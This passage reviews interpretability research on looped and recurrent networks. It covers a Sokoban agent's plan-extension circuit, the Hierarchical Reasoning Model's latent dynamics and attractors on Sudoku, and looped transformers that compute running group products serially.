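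The researchers looked for the same pattern in all the levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not with none. In these levels, the agent without extra time placed its first box about four steps too early. Selecting levels this way guarantees that the two conditions differ somehow, but not that the failures involve hurrying, so the result supports the explanation. The researchers say they are moderately confident in it.

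The agent's ordinary behaviour supports this too. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most of these cycles start within the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six thinking steps removed about 75 percent of these early cycles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Walking in circles therefore seems to have much the same effect as thinking steps.

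The decoded plan also improved faster during cycles, with F1 rising by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 at matched times in other games. This comparison is weaker than it looks because plans were worse when cycles began (51 percent compared with 68 percent) and so had more room to improve.

### Thinking time and A* search

A* is a classical search algorithm. It keeps a list of positions it can reach and repeatedly expands the most promising one, which means generating the positions one move away from it. Taufeeque and colleagues ran A* on the same levels, judging each position by the total distance from the boxes to their nearest targets. The number of nodes A* expanded did not track the number of thinking steps the network needed. (The text says there was no correlation, while the caption of the plot calls it weak.)

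This is evidence against the network running A* with a fixed number of expansions per iteration, but it does not rule out other kinds of search. A* examines positions one at a time, while a convolutional network updates every square at once. A network that extended many paths in parallel would need more iterations for longer paths, regardless of how many positions A* had to examine. This is consistent with the link between thinking steps and solution length.

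Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a value attached to each competing plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. Bush and colleagues interpreted similar plots differently. They saw several plans at a time grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and change when a route turned out to be blocked. They called this parallel bidirectional search, but based the description on selected examples in handmade levels.

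### The circuit that extends the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) largely settled this disagreement by examining the weights. The DRC's state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels represent planned movement directly, so the plan can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value at a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

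The circuit they describe works as follows:

1. The encoded board activates these path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. At each iteration, convolution weights copy the activation to neighbouring squares. In a "box right" channel, one pattern of weights extends the path to the right from a box, and another extends it to the left from a target.
3. Weaker weights pass activation to the channels for other directions, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
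4. Walls produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
5. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In one level where the plan ran into a wall, forcing the negative values there to be positive stopped the backtracking, and the network's planned path went through the wall.

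In the most informative experiment on the role of an iteration, Taufeeque and colleagues set the network's starting state to contain two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The network chose the longer route when both lacked two squares, but chose the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two. Its usual preference for short routes thus comes from the order in which paths are completed, not from a comparison of their lengths.

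So each iteration extends the unfinished paths by a few squares. Neither the rise in solved levels nor the rise in F1 could have established this. This gradual extension explains why longer solutions need more thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues have not interpreted 21 of the network's channels, and they cannot explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. They found similar channels and weights in four more networks trained from different random starts, but all five networks had the same architecture and played the same game.

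### Did the latent state settle?

Neither study by Taufeeque and colleagues measured the step size or searched for fixed points, and Bush and colleagues tracked only the decoded plan in their main experiments. Any convergence they found is therefore in the plan. The network's state could keep moving in directions that the probes don't measure, as DT-Net's state does while its answer stays correct. Even if the state reached a fixed point during the thinking steps, it would stay there only until the agent moved, because a move changes the input.

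Some observations suggest that even the plan does not always last. When Bush and colleagues tested their network on levels with the agent removed, it still formed plans, but in some of these levels it lost the plan after many steps and then represented none.

On boards much larger than those in training, the path channels fade before the two ends of a long route meet. The network failed on winding levels of 16×16 and above however many thinking steps it had. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, which kept the paths active for longer and let the network solve such levels up to 25×25. (The main text gives 1.4 as the factor that helps, but the appendix reports the successes at 1.2.) With a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 level, part of the plan became stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed erratically at every step. The loop and the erratic changes were seen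 in plots of a modified network. Measuring how much the original network's state changes at each step, over a long run of thinking steps, would be a simple way to find out whether it settles.

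## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a looped transformer with 27 million parameters. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues trained it on Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Their training method is based on the assumption that the model's latent state settles. Later researchers found that on Sudoku the state sometimes moves away from a correct answer and sometimes settles on a wrong one. They disagree about whether HRM solves puzzles by reasoning or by guessing.

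### Segments with a loss after each one

HRM has two modules, each with four transformer layers and its own latent state. The low-level module computes a new z_L from the puzzle, the old z_L and the high-level state z_H. After two such updates, the high-level module computes a new z_H from the old z_H and the current z_L. Two of these rounds make up a segment, and the readout takes the answer from z_H. In the notation used so far, h consists of z_H and z_L together, F is a whole segment, and one iteration is one segment. A full run has 16 segments and applies 384 layers in total.

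Training works on one segment at a time:

1. Run one segment from the current state and read out an answer.
2. Compute the loss on that answer and update the weights immediately.
3. Pass the state to the next segment as a fixed set of numbers, so that later gradients can't reach back into this segment.

Training with the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues also starts from an intermediate state without backpropagating through the steps that produced it. HRM is trained to give an answer after every segment, so the early points on its accuracy curve are easier to interpret than those of a network trained only on its last answer.

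Sudoku-Extreme puzzles require a good conventional solver to undo 22 guesses on average. Researchers expand the training set of only 1,000 puzzles by rearranging each one in about 1,000 ways. An answer counts as correct only if all 81 cells are right. HRM solves 55.0 percent of the test puzzles. Wang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for a version of HRM trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

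*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* introduces the two modules to prevent premature convergence. The paper argues that in an ordinary recurrent network, the updates to the state shrink so fast that later iterations contribute nothing. In HRM, each new z_H changes the state that the low-level module is converging to, so that module's updates become large again. The paper treats this continued movement as continued computation, but DT-Net's state also keeps moving long after the network has solved its maze.

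The division into two modules matters little. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced both modules with a single eight-layer module, which performed about as well and trained in less than half the time. They call it a plain transformer, but it still runs for many segments. Those repeated runs matter, because Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer that runs only once solves at most 0.4 percent of the puzzles. Their single-state recurrent transformer solved 51.4 percent, slightly more than HRM on the same 500 puzzles. That figure comes from the training checkpoint that scored best on those puzzles, and two checkpoints later it had dropped to 25.4 percent, so the comparison favors the simpler network.

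*Less is More* (2025), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which keeps two states but updates both with the same module. Ren and Liu report that it reaches 87.4 percent accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

### A gradient that assumes a fixed point

Stopping the gradient between segments saves memory, and HRM also stops it inside a segment. Only the last update of each module contributes to the gradient. Wang and colleagues justify this with the gradient formula from deep equilibrium models, which holds at a fixed point h*. With θ for the weights, it is

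dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse equals the infinite sum I + J + J² + J³ + … The one-step gradient keeps only the I, which leaves

dh*/dθ ≈ ∂F/∂θ

For the halving loop, J = ½ and the sum is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the one-step gradient is half the true value. With J = 0.99 it would be one percent of the true value. When the state is a single number, the one-step gradient still has the right sign, but with several numbers it can miss an effect completely. Suppose the earlier example, which turns (a, b) into (½a + 10b, ½b), also adds θ to the second number at each iteration. The fixed point is then (40θ, 2θ), so the true gradient is (40, 2), but the one-step gradient is (0, 1), which misses the effect of θ on a.

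The derivation therefore assumes that the state has settled and that J is small. Without a fixed point, the exact gradient is still a sum over earlier iterations, but each term involves a different state, so the formula with the single inverse no longer applies. The assumption that J is small conflicts with the purpose of the two modules, because Wang and colleagues wanted HRM to converge slowly. The approximation is best when J is close to zero, as it is for the Newton loop, but such a network converges almost at once.

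The formula assumes that the low-level module runs until it settles, but in practice HRM updates it only twice before z_H changes. Rodrigues and Kang note that Jolicoeur-Martineau had already questioned the approximation for networks that may not converge. Later designs have moved away from the approximation. In one example from *Mimir* (2026), a language model based on a text version of HRM, the gradient passes through the last five module updates.

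A training method can still work even if its derivation fails. Ge and colleagues point out that HRM's training resembles that of consistency models, a kind of diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to turn noisy images into clean ones, and consistency models learn to do this in one step from any noise level. Each HRM segment similarly learns to turn whatever state it receives into the final answer. This explanation doesn't require a fixed point. It is an analogy, not a proof, because a diffusion model trains on examples with controlled amounts of noise, while HRM produces its own intermediate states.

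### Nearly finished puzzles

If HRM has a fixed point at the correct answer, further segments should not change that answer. Ren and Liu found that once HRM had solved a hard test puzzle, the remaining segments did not change its output. They credit Ge and colleagues with verifying the fixed-point property earlier on the same dataset. Ge and colleagues' paper doesn't mention fixed points, but it plots accuracy and output size for individual puzzles against the number of steps.

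The result was different for very easy puzzles, which Ren and Liu made by removing one row, or even a single digit, from complete grids. HRM kept a correct answer only about 75 percent of the time. In one example with a missing row, the answer was correct for two segments and then became wrong. In another, HRM failed at every segment although only one digit was missing. HRM can fail this way because its architecture doesn't force it to copy the given digits into its answer.

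These failures are good evidence against a fixed point, because an answer can't change while the state stays the same. The stable answers on hard puzzles are weaker evidence of a fixed point, since DT-Net's answers were stable too.

The easy puzzles were also unlike the training data, which contained only very hard ones. A grid with one digit missing and a hard puzzle can have the same solution, but they are different inputs, so the block can have a fixed point at the solution for one and not the other. HRM may therefore have learned to preserve solutions only when the input has many blanks.

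Ren and Liu tested this by adding an easier copy of every training puzzle, with a random portion of the hidden digits filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. They also attribute the failures to the one-step gradient, which they argue trains every segment to solve a hard puzzle in one go, so HRM learns stability only late in training. The experiment doesn't test that part of the explanation because it changed the data, not the gradient. Rodrigues and Kang trained a version whose gradient passes through the whole segment, but to study a different question.

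The derivation needs the state to be stable at wrong answers as well as correct ones. When the answer is correct, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change. Most of the learning therefore comes from segments with wrong answers, where the formula matters most but HRM's state may still be moving.

### Four kinds of run

The average loss of HRM, the Sudoku network mentioned earlier, falls smoothly, although the loss on single puzzles drops suddenly. Ren and Liu found that on a typical puzzle the loss quickly falls to a fairly low value and stays there for many segments. It then either falls to zero within very few segments or stays on the plateau until the run ends. HRM is trained to give a good answer after every segment, so an untrained readout can't explain the plateau.

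They plotted the latent states along the two directions in which they varied most, and distinguished four kinds of run:

- The state reaches the correct answer within the first few segments and stays there.
- The state lingers around one point for many segments, then suddenly leaps to the correct answer.
- The state wanders or oscillates, and the answer stays wrong.
- The state converges to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer.

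How often runs converge to a wrong answer is unclear, because the classification was visual and came without counts.

Rodrigues and Kang measured 200 runs, of which 93 solved the puzzle and 107 failed. In the solved runs, the step size of z_H fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, and the cosine similarity of successive states rose above 0.999. In the failed runs, the states stayed spread out and kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang present this as a quantitative counterpart to the wrong fixed points of Ren and Liu, but the oscillation doesn't fit that description well. Runs that had converged to different wrong answers would also be spread out, but they would have stopped moving. On this evidence, the state typically never settles in a failed run, although group averages could hide a minority of runs in which it did.

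The solved runs also ended close together, but this is less informative than it looks because Rodrigues and Kang averaged z_H over all grid positions before comparing the states. Every solved Sudoku contains each digit nine times, so if the state at each cell mainly represents its digit, all solved grids have nearly the same average. The shrinking steps are better evidence of settling, though movements in different cells could cancel out in the average.

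### Competing attractors and the conflict count

To examine the wrong fixed points, Ren and Liu took a puzzle that HRM had solved after a long plateau and ran HRM on it from many starting states. These states lay in the plane that contained the solution and the wrong point where HRM had stayed during the plateau. Runs that started closer to the solution reached it within one or two segments. Runs that started closer to the wrong point moved there first and stayed for a long and variable number of segments, in some cases until the end. A clear boundary separated the two groups of starting states.

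This is stronger evidence than a plot of ordinary runs because the researchers chose the starting states. But it covers only a flat slice of a very large space, since z_H alone has 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells. HRM runs without randomness, so a state drawn into a stable fixed point can never leave it. A place where the state lingers for ten segments and then leaves must therefore be a saddle or a slow point, like those in the flip-flop network, rather than an attractor. Some of the runs that seemed permanently trapped may have been leaving very slowly. Finding the fixed points and computing the eigenvalues at each one could distinguish these cases.

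To find out what the wrong points have in common, Ren and Liu counted the conflicts in the decoded grid. Their measure is

E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

where u runs over the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes, d runs over the digits, and count(d, u) is how often d occurs in u. A grid that obeys all the rules has E = 0. If one cell of a solved grid is changed from 5 to 7, its row, column and box each contain two 7s, so E = 3.

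The count can rise on the way to a solution. Suppose a solved grid has a 5 and a 7 next to each other in the same row and box, and someone swaps them. The row and box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns now has a duplicate, so E = 2. Correcting one of the two cells raises E to 3, even though only one wrong cell remains. Correcting the other then lowers E to 0. Any other change to a single cell also raises E, so a method that changes one cell at a time and accepts only improvements would get stuck at 2.

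Ren and Liu found a similar barrier in HRM. On the straight line from the wrong point to the solution, E rose slightly before falling to zero, and the wrong point appeared to be a shallow local minimum. They caution that it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises E. They mapped E around one pair of points, which doesn't show whether E falls from segment to segment in an ordinary run. E also doesn't depend on the clues, so a grid that solves a different puzzle has E = 0.

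### Solving each puzzle several times

If runs fail because they start in the wrong region, starting them elsewhere should help. Adding noise directly to the latent state solved some extra puzzles but mostly made HRM unstable, so Ren and Liu varied the runs indirectly. They renamed the digits, for example by exchanging all 3s and 8s, and reversed the renaming in the answer. They also used ten checkpoints saved during the second half of training. After discarding runs in which HRM's halting mechanism, which is trained to predict whether the answer is correct, never signalled a stop, they chose the final answer by a vote among the rest.

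| Method | Original training, % solved | With easier puzzles added, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Renamed digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

The rise from 55.0 to 96.9 percent comes from both better training and many more runs per puzzle, so the two results don't use equal compute. The easier training puzzles added about 5 points with a single run and more than 11 with both kinds of repetition. Huang, Geng and Kolter also found that their network solved more Sudokus when they combined runs from different random starts.

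The gain from renaming is also surprising because HRM had seen rearranged puzzles throughout training. Whether it solves a puzzle can still depend on which symbols stand for the digits, whereas a method that had fully learned the rules of Sudoku would treat the symbols alike.

### Guessing or a search that gets stuck

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour resembles guessing more than reasoning, for two main reasons. Most segments make no visible progress, so the answer doesn't improve gradually. Repeated attempts also help much more than they would if HRM worked through each puzzle deliberately.

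Both observations also fit a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a candidate solution and can get stuck where every small change makes it worse. Such a search has plateaus, ends at wrong answers with few conflicts, and does better with several starts. One would also expect it to produce the barrier in E, which would be an odd coincidence if HRM were picking answers blindly. A local search uses the current state to choose the next one, though it isn't deliberate reasoning in the sense Ren and Liu intend.

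The plateau and sudden drop would also fit a systematic search. A solver that tries a digit, follows its consequences and backtracks from contradictions can have many wrong cells until it corrects one crucial guess, and then quickly solve the rest of the grid. Wang and colleagues thought HRM's intermediate Sudoku grids looked like this kind of depth-first search, but said a definitive answer was beyond their scope. Convergence to a wrong answer counts against their interpretation, because a systematic solver would not stop at a grid with conflicts while it had other options left.

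The results of repeated attempts are also hard to explain by guessing alone. If every attempt had an independent 55 percent chance of success, nine attempts would include a correct one for 99.9 percent of puzzles. Ren and Liu took a vote across nine renamed copies of each puzzle and solved 73.2 percent. A vote can reject some correct answers, but a gap this large suggests that attempts at the same puzzle tend to fail together, and that some puzzles are much harder for HRM than others.

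Rodrigues and Kang instead describe HRM as refining a solution step by step while taking account of the constraints. Part of their evidence is that the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over the 16 segments, but the average could fall steadily even if the number on individual puzzles dropped suddenly. They also moved z_H from a later segment to an earlier one in the same run, which raised the share of correct cells by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Moving it from an earlier segment to a later one lowered the share by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Later states are therefore slightly better on average, but this would also be true if the model solved a few puzzles between the two segments.

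Preventing z_H from changing after the first segment reduced the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, from 81.8 to about 73 percent. HRM therefore gets most cells right almost immediately, some of them because they are given in the puzzle, and the remaining segments work on the difficult part of the puzzle. This agrees with the fall in loss before the plateau.

*Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) added noise to the state of one cell and measured how much of the resulting change fell within the same 3×3 box. In HRM's high-level state the share was 37 percent, compared with 11 percent if the change had spread evenly. In the Tiny Recursive Model it was 19 percent. Over further updates the effects reached more of the grid. This looks more like adjusting neighbouring cells and passing on the consequences than replacing the whole grid with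 a new guess.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The 11 percent corresponds to 9 cells out of 81, including the disturbed cell itself, so some of the 37 percent may be noise that stayed in that cell. The measure also counts changes in the disturbed cell's row or column as distant, although Sudoku's rules connect those cells to it just as strongly. The Tiny Recursive Model solves more puzzles with less concentrated effects, so locality is evidently not what makes a network good at Sudoku.

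### Replacing the state with one from another puzzle

In their most revealing experiments, Rodrigues and Kang intervened during a run, either setting one of the two states to zero or replacing it with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. The table gives the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of correct cells for Sudoku and the share of answers that form a valid path for 30×30 mazes. Steps run from 0 to 15.

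| Intervention | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| z_H set to zero at every step | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| z_L set to zero at every step | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| z_H set to zero at the last step only | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| z_H from another puzzle at step 4 | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| z_L from another puzzle at step 4 | −2.3 | −43.2 |
| z_H from another puzzle at the last step | −66.7 | −26 |

HRM is strongly path dependent on Sudoku. Inserting another puzzle's z_H at step 4 was almost as harmful as inserting it at the last step, even though HRM received the correct puzzle throughout and had eleven more segments in which to recover. Its answers moved towards the other puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits. The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues, which also had input injection, recovered completely from the same kind of swap.

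This is some of the best evidence for Ren and Liu's competing attractors, because it comes from 250 pairs of puzzles and doesn't depend on a two-dimensional plot. It also suggests what keeps the state in place. The solution to another puzzle has no conflicts between its cells and is wrong only because it disagrees with the clues. A process that mainly made the cells agree with each other would therefore tend to stay there, while one that regularly checked the clues would tend to leave.

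Zeroing z_H at every step did less damage than zeroing it once at the end, so the size of a drop in accuracy doesn't simply measure how much information was lost. The rest of the network may never have received an all-zero state in training.

HRM's state contains information about conflicts. Linear probes on z_H predicted whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, with 74 percent accuracy at step 0 and 88 percent at the end. But when Rodrigues and Kang removed the directions that the probes used, performance changed no more than it did after removing random directions. They also broke the state down into about 2,000 learned features, and deleting the 50 most active had about the same effect as deleting 50 at random. The Sokoban network was much easier to interpret, since edits along its probe directions changed the agent's moves. In HRM, the conflict information could be spread over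 many directions, or it could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. Neither possibility supports the idea that HRM explicitly computes something like E.

On mazes, by contrast, the share of valid paths rose from 25 percent at step 0 to 89 percent one step later and then levelled off at about 93 percent. Ren and Liu likewise found that HRM solves mazes within the first few segments or not at all. Long plateaus were almost absent and wrong attractors were rare. Most failures came from a state that kept changing. Exchanging the start and the goal, the maze equivalent of renaming digits, raised accuracy only from 74.5 to 76.7 percent, while combining checkpoints raised it to 92.1 percent. The argument that HRM guesses therefore applies mainly to Sudoku, even though both networks have the same architecture and were trained the same way.

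## Looped transformers that multiply group elements

It is hard to tell what each HRM segment contributes because nobody knows what a half-solved Sudoku should look like after a given iteration. Zhang and colleagues instead chose tasks in which every output position has a correct answer that depends on a known number of earlier inputs. They trained about 170 looped transformers with blocks of two or four layers and measured when the answer at each position became final.

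The tasks use groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five objects form the group S₅. The network receives a list of elements g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and must output the running product p_i = g₁ ∘ g₂ ∘ … ∘ g_i at every position i. Suppose three cups stand in the order XYZ, a means "swap the first two" and b means "swap the last two". For the input a, b, a, the correct outputs are YXZ, YZX and ZYX.

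Besides S₅, the experiments use S₄ (the 24 reorderings of four objects), A₅ (the 60 reorderings of five objects that take an even number of swaps) and Z₆₀ (the numbers 0 to 59, added modulo 60). If the group has only two elements, "keep" and "flip", the task is the same as the prefix-sum task.

### Three ways to compute a running product

A serial process multiplies the previous product by the next element, p_i = p_{i−1} ∘ g_i. If each iteration handles one position, a list of length n takes n iterations.

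A parallel scan combines neighbours first. After one iteration, every position stores the product of the last two elements up to that point. After two iterations it stores the product of the last four, and after three, the last eight. This works because the grouping doesn't matter, so (g₁ ∘ g₂) ∘ (g₃ ∘ g₄) gives the same result as multiplying from left to right. A list of 64 elements takes 6 iterations instead of 64.

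A constant-depth shortcut uses the same number of layers for every sequence length. In Z₆₀, a network can add up all the numbers so far at once and take the remainder after division by 60. S₄ also has shortcuts. A₅ and S₅ have none unless two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a looped transformer can solve problems of this type with a number of iterations proportional to log n. Ordinary transformers tend to learn scans. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained them to compose permutations. They predicted that with each layer, a serial process would let a probe decode one more position, whereas a scan would double the number of decodable positions. They found scans, some of which first determined whether the number of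 swaps was even or odd, and no evidence of a serial process or a constant-depth shortcut.

### Why tests on a settled state can't reveal the steps

Once the state has settled, skipping an iteration or comparing successive iterations (for example, by their Jacobians) gives no information about the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues prove this as follows.

Write G(h) = F(h, x) for the block with the input held constant. Suppose the state equals h* from iteration s onwards, with G(h*) = h*. Then:

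1. Applying G to h* any number of times gives h*. Leaving out k iterations after s therefore changes neither the final state nor the answer.
2. The Jacobian of G at an iteration depends only on the state there. That state is h* at every iteration from s onwards, so the Jacobians are all equal.
3. The same is true of anything else that depends only on the state, such as attention patterns.

None of these steps uses the states before s.

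The skipping test is limited even before the state settles. Every iteration applies the same G, so leaving any k iterations out of a run of T is the same as running T − k iterations. The test therefore compares h_T with h_{T−k}, which differ by at most kε if none of the last k steps is longer than ε. In effect, the test gives the accuracy from k iterations earlier. An appendix by Zhang and colleagues describes a refined version whose result depends on where the gap starts, but the starting point can matter only if something besides the state changes between iterations.

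The proof may also bear on a result in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, which fits linear maps that describe how Huginn's state carries over to a later iteration. The maps for iterations 8 and 12 were interchangeable, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. The paper interprets this to mean that the block does the same thing at every iteration. If Huginn's state had nearly settled by then, that alone would produce much of the agreement.

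Zhang and colleagues trained 64 networks on running parity and on adding 1 to a binary number. The networks differed in input injection, position encoding, number of iterations and random seed. All were perfect at the training lengths, but on longer inputs their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Even networks that differed only in their seed ranged from 10 to 95 percent. In the 50 networks with enough solved examples, leaving out one iteration never made a correct answer wrong. The similarities between successive Jacobians, states and attention patterns each had a rank correlation of at most 0.32 with accuracy on longer inputs.

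The proof explains the skipping result well, because the relative step size was below 1 percent over the last third of each run. It doesn't fully explain the other results. Two states separated by a relative step below 1 percent have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, but the reported similarities ranged from 0.59 to 0.94. The similarity measure probably included earlier iterations, so its failure to predict accuracy is a finding about these networks that doesn't follow from the proof.

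### When each position reaches its final answer

Convergence time avoids the problem because it depends on the part of the run before the answer settles. Zhang and colleagues write τ(n, i) for the convergence time at position i of an input of length n, and study how the largest τ in an input grows with n. This maximum should stay constant for a shortcut, grow like log n for a scan, and linearly with n for a serial process.

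They calibrated the measure on parity networks that received one more bit at each iteration, so that no network could solve a position before its bit arrived. The largest τ grew by 1.00 iteration per position, as expected. The calibration is less complete for the other mechanisms. The paper's introduction reports flat results for shortcut networks, but the reported slopes for parity networks with a fixed number of iterations are 0.39 to 0.41. The paper reports no test on a network known to use a scan.

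On S₄ and A₅, every network that learned the task solved the positions from left to right. The solved prefix, the unbroken run of correct answers starting at the first position, grew by a nearly constant number of positions v per iteration. This speed was about the same at lengths of 16, 32 and 64, so doubling the length doubled the number of iterations needed, whereas a scan would have needed only one more iteration.

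The speed depended on how many iterations the network had in training:

| Training iterations for length n | Positions per iteration needed to finish | Measured v, S₄ | Measured v, A₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

So v is approximately the training length divided by the number of training iterations. In a fit to 23 networks, v grew as this ratio to the power 0.98 ± 0.04.

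Part of this law is almost guaranteed, because a serial network that went any slower couldn't finish in time. But the networks also went no faster than they had to, which the time limit doesn't explain. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training prefers the slowest sufficient solution, since they didn't show that faster ones were equally easy to learn. Parity is an exception, because its speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5 however many iterations were available. This may be because attention can combine several bits as easily as one.

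The best evidence against a scan comes from networks trained with log₂ n + 3 iterations, rounded up. For 32 elements this is 8 iterations, while a scan needs only 5. The S₄ networks learned a serial process with v ≈ 2, which needs about 16. The small networks got 69 percent of the positions right with 8 iterations, 97 percent with 16, and only 78 percent with 48. The rise from 69 to 97 percent can't come from a larger input needing more iterations, because the inputs were no longer than those used in training. The networks had no position encoding, which might have made a scan harder to learn, but networks with learned position encodings also used a serial process.

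### Predicting accuracy from the speed

After T iterations the solved prefix covers vT of the n positions, so accuracy should be about vT/n until the prefix reaches the end. The table compares this with the measured accuracy, in percent, for S₅ networks with v = 1 on inputs of 64 elements.

| Iterations T | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 16 | 25 | 26 |
| 24 | 38 | 38 |
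| 32 | 50 | 51 |
| 48 | 75 | 64 |

Up to T = 32 the prediction is within one percentage point, and guessing among 120 elements at the unsolved positions accounts for about half a point. This prediction is much more specific than saying that accuracy will rise. But at T = 48 the networks had solved the equivalent of 41 positions, not 48. The longest training inputs had 32 elements, so the constant speed may hold reliably only up to about that length. The shortfall is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that all ten S₅ networks solved at least 92 percent of whole inputs at twice the training length.

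The law also gives a stopping rule, which is to estimate v at the training lengths and then run the network for n/v iterations, rounded up. For an S₄ network with v = 2.4 and an input of 48 elements, the rule gives 20 iterations, compared with 9 under the log₂ n + 3 schedule. In a plot for one such network, the rule avoided overthinking, and its accuracy was close to the best reached at any number of iterations.

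Stopping when the output stops changing can work less well. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* tested the Kullback–Leibler rule of Geiping and colleagues on multi-step questions and found that it often stopped too early, when the output had barely changed but the network was still uncertain. Requiring low uncertainty as well gave better results. The n/v rule needs no such check, but it works only for tasks where the input length determines the number of steps.

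### Patching one position at one iteration

An answer can become readable some time after the network computes it, so Zhang and colleagues checked τ by patching the state at one position after one iteration.

In a serial process with v = 1, replacing the state at position 10 before iteration 10 should spoil the later products, because each depends on the one before. Replacing it at iteration 20 should be too late to affect positions 11 to 20. The results followed this pattern. Positions that the solved prefix had already passed kept their answers, while later ones became wrong, and the boundary moved at the speed v measured from the readout. In two networks and 72 combinations of position and iteration, no earlier position was ever wrong as a result. (The paper describes the attention as global. If it could only look back, this last result would be guaranteed.)

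This is good evidence that τ tracks the computation itself and not just the readout. Patching parts of the block separately also showed that attention in its first layer carried nearly all the damage between positions.

The networks differed in what happened to an answer after the prefix passed it. The table shows the share of replaced answers that stayed wrong.

| Network | Answers that stayed wrong |
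|---|---|
| A₅, n iterations in training | 2% |
| S₄, log₂ n + 3 iterations | 95% |
| S₄, n/2 iterations | 96% |
| S₅, n iterations | 99% |

The A₅ network repaired damaged answers, while the other three stored each answer once and did not recompute it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by copying the solved prefix from one input into a run on another. The S₄ network kept at least 97 percent of the copied answers, and the A₅ network replaced 99 percent of them with answers to its own input.

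Bansal and colleagues' maze networks recovered from a similar swap, but HRM did not recover on Sudoku. The S₄ network shows that a network can fail to recover and still follow a systematic procedure. It computes each product in order and then stores it, much as the flip-flop network stores its last pulses.

### Which networks handle longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues then asked which measurements at training lengths predict accuracy on longer inputs. For each of three set-ups, they trained 16 networks with different seeds and split them into a better and a worse half by accuracy at lengths 64 and 128. (An appendix gives the lengths as 32 and 64.) For each measurement, the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen network from the better half has a higher value than one from the worse half. A chance of 0.5 means the measurement doesn't help tell the halves apart.

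| Measurement | S₄, log₂ n + 3 iterations | A₅, n iterations | Parity, n iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 32 positions solved in time | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Speed v at length 32 | 0.95 | – | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of successive states | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | 0.10 | – | 0.44 |
| Alignment score | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The measures based on the solved prefix ranked highest in every column. But a value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the prediction can be reversed. On A₅, low cosine similarity identified the better networks almost perfectly. The networks that learned the task were still changing their state, while the failed ones had settled early. On S₄, the Jacobian measure was also strongly informative when reversed.

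These results are consistent with the proof, because a late measurement can differ between networks that succeed and networks that fail even though it can't be used to recover the earlier steps of a settled run. But the results weaken the paper's headline claim that late-state measures fail to predict generalisation. With eight networks in each half there are 64 pairs, so the gap between 1.00 and a reversed 0.97 on A₅ amounts to two pairs. The share of positions solved in time also nearly measures accuracy at length 32, and the comparison didn't include plain accuracy at that length as a predictor.

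### Failed seeds and the role of weight sharing

All these results come from a preprint on networks of at most 25 million parameters, and many training runs failed. Only 8 of 22 networks trained from scratch on A₅ with n iterations learned to multiply long lists. The rest never got past the second position. The law therefore describes only networks that trained successfully.

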